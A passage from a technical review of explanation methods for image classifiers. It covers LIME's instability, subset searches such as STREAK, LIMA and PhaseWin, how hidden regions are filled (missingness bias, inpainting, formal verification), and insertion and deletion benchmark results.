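Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, show a further problem with the separate decisions. They explained a classifier's labelling of a photograph as "hyena", with 99.46% probability, using 1,000 masks and dividing the image into 50, 100, 150 and then 200 regions. As the regions became smaller, the classifier's outputs on the masked images fell within a narrower range, and the coefficients became small and nearly uniform. The explanation no longer singled out any part of the image, even though smaller regions should follow the animal's outline better.

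Rashid and colleagues propose drawing the number of visible regions uniformly, so that the classifier receives nearly empty and nearly complete images as often as half-visible ones. To keep the same target for the fit, they multiply each mask's weight by the ratio of its probability under the original sampling to its probability under the new one. With 30 regions, this ratio is 0.004 for a mask showing five regions and 4.5 for one showing fifteen. Small sets therefore appear more often but still have little influence on the coefficients. They also point out that LIME draws most of its masks from the sizes that have the lowest weight in the Shapley value.

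Half-masked images can also distort a classifier's predictions. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) collected the top labels for 100,000 masked images from LIME runs on 200 photographs. A few classes such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze" dominated, presumably because of the grey patches. An image with only five visible regions is at least as unusual, so searching over small subsets does not avoid this problem.

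### Agreement between repeated runs

Because LIME chooses its masks at random, two runs on the same image can give different explanations. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists this instability among LIME's known problems, along with poor fit, poor locality and slow computation. It points out that when explanations vary, users cannot tell whether the classifier or the explanation method is the cause.

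Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the top 20 regions. Even with more than 2,000 masks, the average Jaccard index was only about 0.4, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 regions on average. LIME's linear model also explained almost none of the variation in the classifier's output.

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because of its weights, but Tan and colleagues blame the weights for its instability. In their analysis, most masks have weights so close to zero that the penalty on large coefficients dominates the fit. However, their formula calculates distance from the number of hidden regions. For an image with 20 regions, half of them hidden, it gives a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, while the default formula described by Garreau and Mardaoui gives 0.50. If the experiments used the first formula,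 they provide little evidence about LIME with its default weights.

*GLIME* modifies LIME by building the weights into the sampling, so that every mask counts equally. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations with 200 to 400 masks. But at the same setting, under their formula, each region is hidden in only about one in nine million samples. Nearly every sample would then be the untouched photograph, and runs could agree without providing any information about the regions.

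A more recent test found much better agreement between runs. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, using Inception V3 and mostly default settings. They took the ten regions with the largest average coefficients, positive or negative, and measured how consistently the runs ranked them. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.889.

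This result does not directly contradict the Jaccard index of 0.4. Kendall's W compares the order of ten regions chosen from the average of all runs, whereas the Jaccard index measures whether separate runs choose the same regions. A region near the cut-off could enter and leave the top five without lowering W much. Both studies also kept the division into regions fixed, as did *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which defines consistency as the average rank correlation between runs. Changing the superpixels would add another source of variation, including for subset searches.

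Stable explanations can still miss the important region. Lindl and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing the fill colour for a photograph labelled "band-aid", and LIME never ranked the plaster first, although the classifier's gradient suggested that it mattered. More masks would not correct this kind of error, because they would only bring the coefficients closer to the same average.

Greedy selection returns the same set every time for a given image, division and fill value, unless there are ties. STREAK and TRACE depend on random draws, so they need the same repeated-run test as LIME.

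### The flower experiment

In 2017, Elenberg and colleagues compared STREAK with LIME on their Inception V3 flower classifier. They used at most 30 superpixels per image and set k = 5 for every method.

They tested three variants of LIME, which differ in how they choose the five regions after running the classifier on the random masks:

- Highest weights fits a linear model to all regions and keeps the five largest coefficients.
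- Forward selection adds one region at a time, choosing the region that most improves the linear fit.
- Lasso is the method from the original LIME paper.

Forward selection greedily chooses regions to maximise how well the surrogate fits the masked images, whereas greedy selection on the classifier maximises the class probability with only the chosen regions visible. The two methods can therefore choose different sets of regions.

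STREAK was about ten times faster than LIME, based on times averaged over a total of 40 runs covering eight example explanations. Elenberg and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to LIME's need to create and classify a large set of random images before it can fit its surrogate model.

An additional experiment supports this. It kept LIME's random masks and linear model but used STREAK to choose the regions for the final regression. The explanations looked similar to those from the other variants, and sometimes better, but the running time was about the same as LIME's. The speedup therefore came from avoiding the random masks, not from choosing regions for the linear model faster.

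The evidence on quality is much weaker. The main comparison shows four correctly classified photographs of a rose, a sunflower and two daisies. Elenberg and colleagues judged by eye that STREAK had picked out the flowers, while some of the LIME variants had not. In another example, they explained the two most likely labels for one image. All methods chose similar regions for the top label, "sunflower", but STREAK and the combined method chose the most rose-like parts for the second, "rose".

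These judgements assume that a good explanation shows the flower, although the classifier may also rely on leaves or the background. Elenberg and colleagues do not report the class probabilities for the sets each method chose, which would have taken one query per set. They also do not compare STREAK with ordinary greedy selection on the images. They could have run an exact test by dividing some photographs into 15 regions and checking all 4,944 sets of up to five regions. The experiment shows that direct selection can be fast and give plausible results, but not that it finds better sets than LIME.

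### The cost of each approach today

The tenfold speed-up depends on how many masks LIME uses. With the usual 1,000 masks, LIME takes 1,000 queries regardless of the number of regions or the value of k. Greedy selection of five regions takes 140 queries for an image with 30 regions and 490 for one with 100. But ranking every region greedily takes more than 1,000 queries for images with 45 or more regions.

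Chen and colleagues, who introduced LIMA, reduce the number of evaluations needed for a full ranking in a 2025 extended version of their paper. The new search builds the ranking from both ends. At each step, it adds the best remaining region to the front, then tests the eight lowest-scoring candidates for a place at the back. For 49 regions, this takes 805 evaluations instead of 1,225, although each evaluation can require two queries.

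Computing time matters less than it did in 2017, so for a single photograph on current hardware, the choice between the methods depends more on the quality of the regions than on speed. Ribeiro and colleagues reported about ten minutes for each Inception explanation, while Lindl and colleagues measured an average of 4.4 seconds on a modern graphics processor. LIME can also process its masks in large batches because it draws them all in advance. Greedy selection can test the candidates for one step together but must finish that step before starting the next.

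### Direct evidence on quality

Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a greedy method on text rather than images. They trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that each prediction relied on at most ten words, and those words were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. The greedy method removed the most influential word at each step until the prediction changed or it had removed ten words. It did much worse than LIME on decision trees, where removing a single word often had no effect.

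This result favours LIME for finding all the features a classifier uses, but it is less informative about choosing the best k regions. The greedy method started from the complete text and could stop before removing ten words, which limited how many of the known words it could recover. A search for a sufficient set would start from an empty text and might correctly leave out redundant words, which this test would count as missed.

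In their extended paper, Chen and colleagues argue that averaging can hide effects that depend on context, especially when complementary regions rarely appear together or when a region helps in some contexts and hurts in others. They allow for both kinds of interaction and no longer claim that LIMA's score is submodular or that its search has a guarantee.

To see how often strong interactions might occur, they added regions in LIMA's order to 1,000 correctly classified images for each of three models and counted the steps at which the model's response changed by more than 0.5. Such changes were more common in the larger or more pre-trained models. They also compared 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect predictions from another model, ImageBind. Large drops were more common for the incorrect predictions.

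Large jumps could come from regions that work together, as the ear and muzzle do, but Chen and colleagues note that a single strong region could also cause one. Interactions between regions don't always mislead a surrogate. In the dog example, the linear fit finds the complementary pair that greedy selection misses, while in the car example redundant regions mislead the fit. Stronger interactions could therefore make either method perform worse, depending on whether the regions mainly complement or duplicate each other.

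## How hidden regions are filled in, and how much the explanation depends on it

LIME and the subset searches both run the classifier on images with some regions hidden, so the score f(S) is undefined until someone chooses a fill value. A different fill value can change which regions the method selects.

### Three meanings of "these regions suffice"

Suppose the scores for the dog photograph came from images with the hidden regions filled in black. The table adds invented scores for two pairs of regions, the ear and muzzle (EM) and the muzzle and body (MB), under three other fills.

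| Hidden regions contain | EM | MB |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| The dataset's mean colour | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A blurred copy of the original | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Pieces of a cat photograph | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Average of the four | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Lowest of the four | 0.30 | 0.38 |

EM is the better pair with black, and MB is better with the mean colour. EM has the higher average, but MB has the better worst case. The claim that a set of regions suffices can therefore mean three things:

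- Under one fill value, the score is high or the label stays the same with that particular fill.
- On average, the score stays high or the label usually survives when the fill is random.
- Under every fill, nothing that the rules allow in the hidden regions changes the label.

Most of the methods described so far fill hidden regions with a single value, but the colour it represents can depend on preprocessing. ReX, the tool that approximates minimal sets of pixels, writes zeros into the image after preprocessing. Kelly and colleagues point out that zero isn't necessarily black. If preprocessing subtracts the dataset's mean colour, zero represents that colour.

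The average version also requires choosing a distribution of fills. Independent random pixels are easy to produce but look like noise. Fills taken from real images that match the visible regions would be more realistic, but almost no such images exist, so in practice a model has to generate the fills.

### Sufficiency on average

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, keep the pixels in S and replace the rest with random values. If Φ(x) is the class score of the original image and Φ(y) that of the partly random one, the distortion of S is

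D(S) = E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²],

where E is the average over random fills. The explanation is the smallest set with D(S) ≤ ε. This is the reverse problem from the start of the report, with quality fixed and size minimised. The name comes from lossy compression, which trades the length of a description against the error in what it reproduces.

The distortion, D(S), also penalises scores that vary between random fills. If the original image scores 0.5 and the filled images score 0 and 1 equally often, their average equals the original score, but D(S) is still 0.125.

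To find such sets, Macdonald and colleagues let each pixel be partly visible and minimise the distortion plus a penalty on the total visibility. They avoid sampling by estimating how the mean and variance of the random pixels change from layer to layer, which requires access to the network's internals. On two image datasets, they report better results than established methods, especially for small sets. They compare methods by the trade-off between set size and distortion, which favours their own method because it is designed to minimise distortion.

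*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies a simpler version of the problem in which each feature is 0 or 1. A set of features is δ-relevant if the label stays the same with probability at least δ when those features are held fixed and the others are random.

One of their small examples shows how much the three meanings can differ. A function outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if feature 3 is 0. The input to explain is 1, 1, 1, so the output is 1.

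- If hidden features become 0, the smallest sufficient set is empty, because hiding feature 3 is enough to give an output of 1.
- If hidden features are random, the empty set keeps the output in 62.5% of cases, and feature 1 alone keeps it in 75%. For δ = 0.75, one feature is enough.
- Only features 1 and 2 together keep the output under every fill.

Showing feature 3 alone lowers the probability from 62.5% to 25%, so the average version is not monotone. A classifier's score under a single fill value may not be monotone either.

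Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for ½ ≤ δ < 1. The NP part comes from the number of possible sets, and the PP part from checking whether a large enough share of all possible fills keeps the label for a given set.

Sampling mostly removes the second difficulty. With 100 random fills, the standard error of an average score is at most 0.05. Wäldchen and colleagues formalise this by ignoring sets whose probability is just below the threshold, which reduces the complexity to NP^BPP, where BPP covers problems that random sampling can solve efficiently. With 100 fills per set, greedy selection of five regions out of 30 would take 14,000 queries instead of 140.

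The search remains hard because, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set at most d^(1−α) times the size of the smallest one, where d is the number of features and α is any constant above zero. Returning the whole input already guarantees a factor of d, and no such algorithm can guarantee much better.

The proof builds a classifier from a logical formula. The classifier outputs 1 if its first group of inputs makes the formula true, or if every input in a second, much longer group is 1. The input to explain is all ones. If some assignment makes the formula true, fixing part of the first group is enough to make an output of 1 very likely. If none does, the explanation must include almost the whole second group. An algorithm that could reliably tell whether the smallest explanation is small or huge would therefore determine whether the formula can be true, which is an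 NP-complete problem.

These are worst-case results for specially built classifiers as the number of features grows, and they do not show that typical photographs are hard. With 30 regions and k = 5, one could test all 174,437 sets with 100 fills each, using about 17 million queries.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues prove that no bounded approximation of the smallest set is possible for a single prediction, even under very simple assumptions. An efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the smallest set when the explanation covers a whole fixed dataset. This helps little with photographs, because the same object can appear in different positions and no fixed set of pixels would cover them all.

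### Sufficiency under every fill

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, analyse the strictest version of sufficiency, in which no way of filling the hidden features may change the label, for neural networks with yes-or-no features. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete, since one fill that changes the label disproves sufficiency, but confirming it means ruling out every such fill. Finding a sufficient set of at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is harder still, because an NP search would need instant answers to other NP problems to solve it.

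| Meaning | Checking one set | Deciding whether a set of at most k exists |
|---|---|---|
| One fill value | One query | NP-complete |
| Average over random fills | PP-hard, but sampling gives a good estimate | NP^PP-complete |
| Every fill | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For photographs, the strictest version is also nearly useless if hidden pixels can take any value. The hidden regions could then contain a large, clear cat, so few sets of visible regions would keep the label "dog".

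Researchers who verify explanations formally therefore usually restrict each hidden pixel to a small range around its original value. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) call a set of pixels sufficient if changing the other pixels within a radius ε of the original image never changes the label. In the seven-hour test on colour photographs described below, ε is 16/255, so a "hidden" pixel can change by at most 16 of its 255 brightness steps and a person would still see the whole picture. Such a proof does not cover black fill, which is far outside the permitted range for most pixels.

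The proofs track the range of values each part of the network can take. In one of Bassan and colleagues' examples, a tiny network has three inputs, two fixed at 1 and the third free to vary between 0 and 1. The output for class 1 lies between 15 and 22, and the output for class 2 between 46 and 55. Since the output for class 2 is always higher, the network predicts class 2 whatever the free input is.

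The standard method for finding a small set starts with every pixel fixed and tries to release them one at a time. Each time, a verifier program checks whether any permitted change to the released pixels could alter the label. If no change could, the newly released pixel stays free. This takes one verification per pixel, and each takes exponential time in the worst case.

Bassan and colleagues speed up the process by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network's output ranges include every output of the original, so a set that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original. If the proof fails, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds on handwritten digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on traffic signs.

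They also tested sets from Anchors and SIS (sufficient input subsets), two methods that rely on sampling instead of proof. Across 100 images per dataset, the sets from Anchors were sufficient in 25% of cases for digits, 3% for small colour photographs and 17% for traffic signs. The figures for SIS were 22%, 0% and 6%. Passing a sampled test is therefore weak evidence that a set is sufficient under every fill, even when hidden pixels can barely change, though neither method is designed to guarantee this.

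The largest networks in this line of research are still small by current standards. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, measured these averages for handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels:

| Network | Nonlinear units | Radius ε (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 21 seconds |
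| Two hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 48 seconds |
| Three-layer convolutional | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| Seven-layer convolutional | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 74 minutes |

For the two larger networks, the verifier often ran out of time before reaching an answer about a pixel. The usual method then keeps that pixel in the explanation, as if it were known to matter. De Palma and colleagues instead mark it "unknown" and let it vary in later checks, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the classification. On the largest network, this reduced the time per digit from about four hours to 74 minutes. For small colour photographs, the time fell from seven hours to just under two.

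The explanations remain large. For the seven-layer network, they covered on average 457 of a digit's 784 pixels. Of these, 207 came with a concrete change of label and about 249 were unknown. Both convolutional networks had also been trained to resist small changes to their inputs. De Palma and colleagues tested only networks with simple piecewise-linear units, so the results do not extend to vision transformers.

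### Missingness bias

If proofs are impractical, the hidden regions have to be filled with a single value, and the classifier may respond to the fill itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, comparing ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

They divided each photograph into 196 square patches and removed them step by step. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, they deleted the corresponding tokens, the units a transformer converts patches into, so the network processed only the remaining patches. They removed patches in random order, from most to least salient, and from least to most salient. For both networks, they ranked salience using ResNet-50's saliency map.

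When half of each image was removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S continued to spread its predictions fairly evenly over the classes. ResNet-50 also changed its label quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. Losing important evidence can hardly explain this. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. When ViT-S changed its label, the new one was usually related to the old.

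Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. It also appeared in four other convolutional networks, including Inception V3, which Elenberg and colleagues used in their flower experiment. Replacing black with the mean colour, a random colour or random noise made little difference, and using superpixels did not remove the bias either. Very large patches reduced it, so it may be weaker with 30 superpixels than with 196 patches. However, showing only five of the 30 regions hides far more of the image.

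The bias affects explanations as well as predictions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed only slightly more than random ones would. For ViT-S, the agreement was perfect, but only because regions were hidden by deleting their tokens, which involves no fill colour.

A second, more informative test removes the highest-ranked patches and checks how often the label changes. With ResNet-50, LIME's ranking did no better than a random order or a ranking made for a different network. With ViT-S, the ranking LIME made for that network changed the label fastest, followed by one made for another copy of ViT-S trained from a different random start. The ranking made for ResNet-50 and the random order had little effect. This suggests that the test can identify a faithful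 explanation when the network still works well with patches missing, but not when almost any black patch disrupts it.

In another experiment, people were removed from 21,634 photographs to test which other objects the networks still reported. ResNet-50's predictions for those objects were more likely to change than the transformer's.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise warns that removing pixels at random can add information that confuses a model. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends deleting tokens, for the same reasons as Jain and colleagues. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) proposes masking the intermediate layers too, so that the network processes only the visible part of the image, and reports that this greatly reduces the influence of the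 mask's colour and shape. Deleting tokens and masking intermediate layers both require access to the network's internals, so neither can be used on a strict black-box classifier.

Missingness bias also complicates comparisons between classifiers. Kelly and colleagues searched for the smallest sets of pixels that kept the label, using the same fill for 15 networks. These sets covered an average of 5% of the image for one ConvNeXt model and 24% for Inception V3. A small set could mean that the network needs little evidence, or that it is little affected by blank surroundings. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their masked images are unlike the training data, and suggest that the size of the set indicates how well a network handles such images.

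### Unfamiliar inputs and search

A search may be especially prone to this problem because it tries many masked images and keeps the one with the highest score. It can therefore select regions whose masked image is unlike the classifier's training images but happens to get a confident output.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examine how filling in hidden regions affects explanations. They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. But on inputs unlike that data, the model's output also depends on chance factors such as its random initialization, so two equally accurate models could give different explanations for reasons unrelated to the task.

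They ran experiments on six text datasets, hiding words instead of image regions, and compared several search methods with LIME, Anchors and a gradient-based method. Only their parallel local search, which improves many candidate sets at once, consistently did better than random search. It beat the next-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 points on a measure of necessity. These higher scores are only useful if the model's output on masked inputs is meaningful, so they recommend including masked inputs in training.

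### Leakage through the shape of the mask

The mask itself can also reveal the class. If a method hides the most important pixels of a bird, it may leave a hole shaped like a bird. In information terms,

I(V, M; C) = I(M; C) + I(V; C | M),

where C is the class, M is the pattern of hidden pixels and V is the content of the visible ones. The first term on the right is what the pattern alone reveals. A test that measures only the total cannot separate this from the evidence in the visible pixels.

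In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed tests that hide pixels in order of importance. They found that the shape of the hidden area can leak information about the class, which strongly affects the results, and that different versions of these tests can rank the same explanation methods differently. The risk of leakage is greatest when a test retrains the classifier on the masked images, because the new classifier can learn to predict the class from the shape of the mask, much as L2X's predictor can learn to predict it from which regions the selector chose.

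ROAD (Remove and Debias) makes hidden regions harder to detect by replacing each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adding a little noise. Neighbouring hidden pixels depend on each other, so ROAD solves for all of them together. With this fill, different versions of the test agreed better, and skipping retraining cut computation by up to 99%. The smooth fill suits scattered pixels better than large superpixels, where it leaves a broad blur that a classifier might still detect.

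Leakage is less of a threat to f(S) when the classifier stays fixed, because the classifier cannot have learned a code from the masks. It can still recognise a familiar silhouette, so if the chosen regions form the outline of a dog against black, the outline may contribute to the score along with the fur inside it.

### Training with masks, blurring and generated fills

One remedy is to train the classifier on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. ResNet-50 then kept its predicted labels until many more patches were removed, and LIME's explanations for it were clearly better than random ones. ViT-S behaved almost the same as before, which supports the view that deleting tokens had not disrupted its predictions much before retraining.

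Retraining produces a different classifier, so an explanation of the retrained ResNet-50 may not apply to the original. This remedy therefore suits developers who can train with masks before they deploy a model, but not outsiders who want to explain a model already in use.

Blurring requires no retraining, and Jain and colleagues found that it reduced the bias in ResNet-50 compared with a plain colour, but did not eliminate it. They could also roughly make out the class of fully blurred photographs by eye. If a classifier can do the same, the hidden regions still contribute to the score. Suppose the dog photograph scores 0.02 when completely black but 0.40 when completely blurred. A pair of regions that scores 0.85 then adds 0.83 in the first case but only 0.45 in the second. Reporting the score with every region hidden takes one query and lets readers see this difference.

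An inpainting model, which is trained to complete partly missing images, can fill the hidden regions with plausible content to keep the picture realistic. The 2019 paper that collected LIME's "jigsaw puzzle" labels used such a model in three explanation methods and reported results that were more accurate and depended less on the settings.

Filling hidden regions with a generator can put back the evidence that the mask was meant to remove. Given a dog's ear and muzzle, a good inpainting model will probably draw the rest of the dog. The classifier then receives an image of a whole dog, and its score partly measures what the generator could reconstruct. This is a reasonable measure of how much information the visible regions contain, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would recognise a dog from the ear and muzzle alone. Scoring several random completions would at least show how much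 the result depends on what the generator fills in.

### Uncertainty-aware subset selection

A search can also try to avoid masked images on which the classifier seems unsure. Gupta and colleagues do this in the December 2025 method that adapts LIMA. Their score is

F(S) = μ₁ confidence + μ₂ effectiveness + μ₃ consistency + μ₄ collaboration,

where the μ values are weights and the last three parts come from LIMA. The confidence part works as follows:

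1. Add random noise to the network's weights, scaled to each layer. Add more noise if the image's features are far from the average of the training data.
2. Run the image through the altered network and measure how sensitive the output is to each layer's activations.
3. Repeat this several times and average the sensitivities.
4. Measure how far they lie from those of the training images.
5. Rescale these distances from 0 to 1 within the batch of images, and subtract the result from 1.

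The last step makes the confidence relative to the batch. One image in each batch gets full confidence and another gets none, even if all are equally strange. A set's score can therefore depend on the other images in the batch, which undermines the claim that F is a submodular function of the set.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on photographs that differed from the training data, but did not vary how hidden regions were filled in. The table shows insertion scores for a bird species classifier, with superpixels as regions.

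| Photographs | LIMA | With the new confidence part |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar bird dataset | 0.725 | 0.737 |
| Another bird dataset | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Everyday non-animal images | 0.311 | 0.349 |
| Distorted photographs of familiar birds | 0.368 | 0.380 |

The new score did better in every row, but the gains are small compared with the losses from the shift. The gap between the familiar birds and the other bird dataset shrank from 0.202 to 0.182, while the gap for the distorted photographs stayed at 0.357. Some of the gap may also come from the classifier being less confident about the complete photograph, which usually lowers the insertion score even for the best possible ordering.

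For the object detector Grounding DINO, the insertion score improved in all eight combinations of dataset and region type, but the deletion score worsened in seven. On the familiar dataset with superpixels, insertion rose from 0.351 to 0.373, but deletion, where lower is better, rose from 0.073 to 0.126. Regions chosen with the new score therefore restored the detection sooner, but removing them damaged it less. Neither experiment changes the fill, so neither shows whether the method makes explanations less dependent on it.

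### What a subset found with one fill value can show

A score of 0.85 for the ear and muzzle on black means only that the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.85 for that image. The pair might score poorly on grey, and the classifier might rely on different regions when the whole photograph is visible.

When hidden regions are filled with black, a low score for a class such as "dog" is more ambiguous than a high one. Jain and colleagues found that black patches pushed predictions towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". This bias would normally lower the score for "dog", so it is unlikely to explain a high one. A low score could mean either that the visible regions lack evidence or that the mask disrupted the classifier. For "crossword puzzle", a high score is the more ambiguous result, because the mask itself may produce it. Tests of whether a region is necessary have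 the same weakness, since a drop in the score after hiding the region could come from the black patch instead of the missing content.

A few extra queries can narrow down the cause. Hiding random regions of the same total size shows how much of a drop comes from masking in general. Keeping the mask but replacing the visible regions with pieces of unrelated images shows whether the outline alone can produce the label. Scoring the chosen set under three other fills takes only three queries, but finding out whether a different set would have been chosen under those fills requires rerunning the search with each one. If the search chooses the same regions with black, the mean colour and a blur, the choice of fill probably did not determine the explanation. If it chooses them only with black, the explanation should include the black fill as one of its conditions.

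## Benchmark experiments that insert and delete regions

Subset searches score better than heatmap methods on the insertion and deletion benchmarks, often by a wide margin. But the comparison favours subset searches, because they maximise almost the same quantity that the benchmarks measure.

The usual baselines are RISE and HSIC, which both treat the classifier as a black box. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, runs the classifier on many randomly masked images and rates each pixel by the classifier's average score on the images where that pixel is visible. HSIC, the method in *Making Sense of Dependence*, also uses random masks, but rates each patch by how strongly the classifier's output depends on whether the patch is visible. The method is named after the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a general measure of statistical dependence. Both methods produce heatmaps, which the benchmarks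 convert into an order for revealing or hiding parts of the image.

### LIMA on faces and birds

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested LIMA on photographs of faces and birds. They used one photograph of each of 2,000 people from each of two face datasets, and 600 correctly classified bird photographs, three for each of 200 species. LIMA formed its regions from heatmaps produced by HSIC.

| Dataset | Insertion, HSIC | Insertion, LIMA | Deletion, HSIC | Deletion, LIMA |
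|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-A (faces) | 0.569 | 0.575 | 0.115 | 0.105 |
| VGG-Face2 (faces) | 0.669 | 0.671 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 0.684 | 0.726 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

On average, LIMA improved the insertion score by 2.5% and the deletion score by 4.9%. It improved weaker heatmaps more. For example, Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a network's activations and gradients, scored 0.372 for insertion on Celeb-A, and LIMA raised this to 0.493 when it started from Grad-CAM's heatmap.

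These results depended heavily on the heatmap. When Chen and colleagues instead made each square of a 10 by 10 grid a region, LIMA's insertion score on the birds fell to 0.616 and its deletion score worsened to 0.102, so HSIC alone did better on both measures. On Celeb-A, LIMA reached an insertion score of 0.562 when it maximised only the effectiveness part of its score, which ignores the class. The heatmap probably helped by gathering the important patches into a few regions, but that can't be the whole reason, because the same regions gave only 0.229 when LIMA maximised only the consistency part.

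In their extended 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues replaced the heatmap with 49 superpixels and gave the consistency and collaboration parts much more weight. The insertion score on the birds rose to 0.775. The gain on faces stayed small, with a score of 0.585 on Celeb-A. They attribute this to the alignment of face photographs, which leaves fewer complex interactions between regions.

### PhaseWin on ImageNet

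The PhaseWin experiments of June 2026 give a more even comparison. Gu and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet validation photographs and ran each of three classifiers until it had labelled 5,000 images correctly and 2,000 wrongly. The classifiers were CLIP ViT-L/14, a CLIP model built on the convolutional network ResNet-101, and an ordinary ResNet-101. The researchers divided each image into 50 superpixels and combined each heatmap's values within each superpixel, so that all methods ordered the same regions.

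The table gives the results for correctly classified images. "Plain gradient" is the simplest heatmap, which rates each pixel by how much a small change in it would affect the class score.

| Method | Insertion, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Deletion, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Queries, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Insertion, CLIP ResNet-101 | Insertion, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 | 0.653 | 0.793 |
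| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 | 0.598 | 0.767 |
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.262 | 1,536 | 0.441 | 0.613 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 | 0.463 | 0.608 |
| Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | one backward pass | 0.350 | 0.465 |

Greedy selection scored best in every column except queries. PhaseWin reached 97% of greedy's insertion score on two of the classifiers and 92% on the CLIP ResNet-101, with roughly half as many queries. It also beat HSIC and RISE with fewer queries than either.

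The size of the lead over heatmaps depends on how the benchmark is run. In their extended paper, Chen and colleagues also tested 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images on CLIP ViT-L/14. LIMA scored 0.744 on insertion, compared with 0.535 for RISE, 0.440 for HSIC and 0.194 for the plain gradient. HSIC and RISE had just 500 queries each in that test, which may have hurt them. But the plain gradient uses a single pass in both tests, and its score differs between them by about as much as HSIC's, so the number of queries is probably not the main reason for the heatmaps' low scores. A likelier reason is that Chen and colleagues revealed the heatmaps' pixels individually, and scattered pixels show little of an object compared with a superpixel, which shows a coherent piece of it. Some of the advantage of subset search over heatmaps may therefore come from the superpixels.

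The search methods also lead on insertion for object detectors, but not always on deletion. In their 2025 paper on PhaseWin, Gu and colleagues tested Grounding DINO on everyday photographs from the MS COCO dataset. With 50 regions, greedy selection scored 0.520 on insertion, PhaseWin 0.479 and RISE 0.441. On deletion, RISE's 0.040 was slightly better than PhaseWin's 0.042 and close to greedy selection's 0.038.

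### Better starting sets: TRACE and CoPAIR

The July 2026 tests of TRACE and CoPAIR used the same three classifiers with 64 superpixels. Gu and colleagues used each method to choose a starting set for greedy selection. On CLIP ViT-L/14, starting with TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868.

| Method | Insertion, CLIP ResNet-101 | Deletion, CLIP ResNet-101 | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Deletion, ResNet-101 |
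|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 0.668 | 0.046 | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 0.075 | 0.839 | 0.145 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 0.848 | 0.142 |

Both methods also used 9% to 17% fewer queries than plain greedy selection on these two classifiers. The insertion scores show that greedy selection's first choices are often not the best. But the deletion scores worsened in all four cases, probably because TRACE and CoPAIR choose the starting set only for sufficiency, while greedy selection in these tests also took necessity into account.

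Gu and colleagues attribute CoPAIR's success on the CLIP ResNet-101 to the network's tendency to rely on broad areas of the image, which suits CoPAIR's large groups of superpixels. In a smaller test on 500 photographs, they enlarged TRACE's starting set from 8 to 20 regions. The deletion score improved from 0.072 to 0.058, but the insertion score stayed near 0.68, below CoPAIR's 0.70.

### Explaining wrong predictions

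If a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "cat", we can search for regions that explain either label. A search for "cat" finds regions that produce the wrong label on their own, which may show what misled the classifier. A search for "dog" finds regions that would have produced the right label on their own, so something in the rest of the image outweighed them.

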